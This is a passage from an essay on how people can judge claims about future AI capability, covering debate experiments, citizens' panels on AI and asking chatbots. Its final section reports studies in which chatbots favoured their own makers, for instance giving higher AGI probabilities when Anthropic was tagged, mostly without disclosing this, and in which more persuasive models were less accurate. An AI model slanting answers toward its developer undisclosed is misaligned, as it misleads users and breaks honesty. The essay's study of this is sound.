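There is also a ceiling on how often a judge can be right about the future. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has probability $p$. The best possible judge who has to answer yes or no will be right with probability

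$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

If METR's time horizon has a 60% chance of passing 200 hours by November 2027, even a perfect judge has only a 60% chance of picking the right side, and no debate can raise that to 88%. A judge of forecasts should therefore give a probability instead of picking a winner.

In one condition of the study by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. If a debate on one fact about supersonic airliners may not help people judge another, a debate on this year's benchmark scores is unlikely to help them much in judging claims about superintelligence.

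Debate should be more useful for the parts of a claim that people can already check. If two debaters disagreed over whether METR found that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, one of them could quote METR. Debate also ensures that someone answers each objection, which nobody did for the readers whose estimates fell after they saw a list of counterarguments. The Harvard event, with one advocate and a questioner, was closer to consulting a single adviser than to a debate.

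However, the debaters in these experiments were copies of the same model, so neither side had the better speaker, a safeguard that real debates about AI lack.

### Citizens' panels

In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a cross-section of the public and give them briefing material. Participants discuss it in small groups, question experts, and fill in a survey before and after. One of the largest on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 who only filled in the surveys. Participants discussed what rules chatbots should follow, such as whether they should be allowed to seem human.

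Unusually, the organisers also tested participants' knowledge with five questions, all answered in the briefing material. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered three of them correctly, before and after.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| How do chatbots work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
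| What data do language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Participants learned something: on questions with a single right answer, more answered correctly and fewer answered "don't know". But after a weekend with experts, half of the American participants still couldn't say what an AI "hallucination" was, and three-quarters didn't know what language models learn from. Judging whether AI will surpass human intelligence requires much more than knowing these basics.

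The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Participants may have liked AI more because they understood it better, or because the briefing material favoured it. Meta, which sells AI products, chose the four countries and ran the event with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts.

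Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024. According to Missions Publiques, one of the three firms that ran it, the citizens chose the themes themselves over three weekends, starting from demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. Speakers from universities, business and government responded to their questions, and an oversight committee monitored the process. The organisers chose not to describe how AI works because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological".

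Members of the Belgian panel changed their views much more than Meta's participants did. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They also became surer that people drawn by lot can develop a vision for the future on complex issues (from 3.8 to 4.4). The results don't show whether the new views were better founded than the old ones, and the panel had no lesson on the technology, though one might have made its views better founded. One member abstained on a recommendation he agreed with, because he felt he couldn't follow the debate well enough.

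Participants in other deliberations have also become warmer towards AI. CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford, describes a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI to resettle refugees, help welfare claimants into work and decide on parole. Participants learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them. Greater knowledge may explain the shift in all three events, but support for a use of AI depends on values as well as facts, so more support isn't the same as better judgement.

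Organisers have tried to make the briefing material more independent. Academics and non-profit groups checked it for balance before a forum in November 2025 in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the forum. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove the obvious conflict of interest, but somebody would still have to choose the speakers, and in a debate on superintelligence, the choice between a speaker like Hinton and one like LeCun could decide the outcome.

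None of these events asked participants to forecast what AI would be able to do, so they can't show whether deliberation improves such forecasts. Organisers could ask both the participants and the control group a few forecasting questions whose answers will be known within a year, at very little expense.

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that a chatbot's influence on a user's views should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic. This standard is reasonable for policy questions, where people have to weigh competing values, but for a claim about capability it would be better to check whether the user's view moved towards the truth.

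### Asking a chatbot

Few people who wonder about a claim in the news will ever sit on a citizens' panel, but most can ask a chatbot. A chatbot that gives one answer is much like the single adviser in the debate experiments. Rahman and colleagues found that judges followed a wrong adviser about as readily as a right one. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

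If an adviser is right on a share $r$ of questions, and people respond as these judges did, their accuracy will be

$$0.84\,r + 0.37\,(1 - r)$$

People who follow an adviser that is right 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time, the same as after a debate. If the adviser is right more often than that, people would do better to listen to it than to rely on a debate. Debate had an advantage in these experiments only because the researchers made the adviser wrong half the time.

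Chatbots are well above that threshold on well-documented facts. When Carro and colleagues put their claims about little-known science and technology directly to five commercial models, the models got between 85% and 93% right, while people who had read a whole debate got 58%. So someone who asks a chatbot what METR measured, or what a proof checker does, will usually get a true answer. But there is no such score for claims about AI in 2035, so $r$ is unknown for them.

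A chatbot's answer can be convincing without being accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also made them less accurate. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and instructions by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than a model's size or tailoring its arguments to the user. How persuasive a chatbot is may therefore depend mostly on choices its developer made, which the user can't see.

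The developer also has a stake in this subject. People who ask ChatGPT whether AI will surpass human intelligence are asking a product about its maker's claims, and a human adviser with a similar stake would have to declare it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers favour the companies that made them. They gave models a message from Gary Marcus arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, and asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI with language models. They varied only which AI company the message tagged. The tag should not have affected the answer, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the message tagged Anthropic, and mostly did not mention this in the reasoning they showed. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly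 biased against Google.

Asking only for sources doesn't avoid the problem. In another test, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid one asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how workers can make dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the better-paid offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an offer from Anthropic. A chatbot could shape a reading list about superintelligence in the same way without stating anything false.

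Betley and colleagues say that many of the biases are small, and that their tests don't rank companies fairly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, other researchers have found related patterns. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) covers 21 models from seven companies and 206 news stories that reflected badly on those companies. Some, but not all, of the models played down their own maker's controversies. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models given a false identity preferred the company associated with that identity, even when the company was fictitious. That suggests some of the favouritism comes from the identity a model adopts rather than from a company training it to be loyal.

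A user can't detect any of this from one conversation, because the bias appears only when researchers compare many answers to slightly different questions. Leaving company names out of the question removes one cue, though Betley and colleagues suspect that bias also occurs without such cues. Asking a chatbot for the strongest case on each side makes its answer more like a debate than a single adviser's opinion. Asking models from rival companies should help with bias towards any one maker, but not with a bias that all the makers share. All of them gain if people believe that AI is about to become far more capable, and nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots are biased towards that view.
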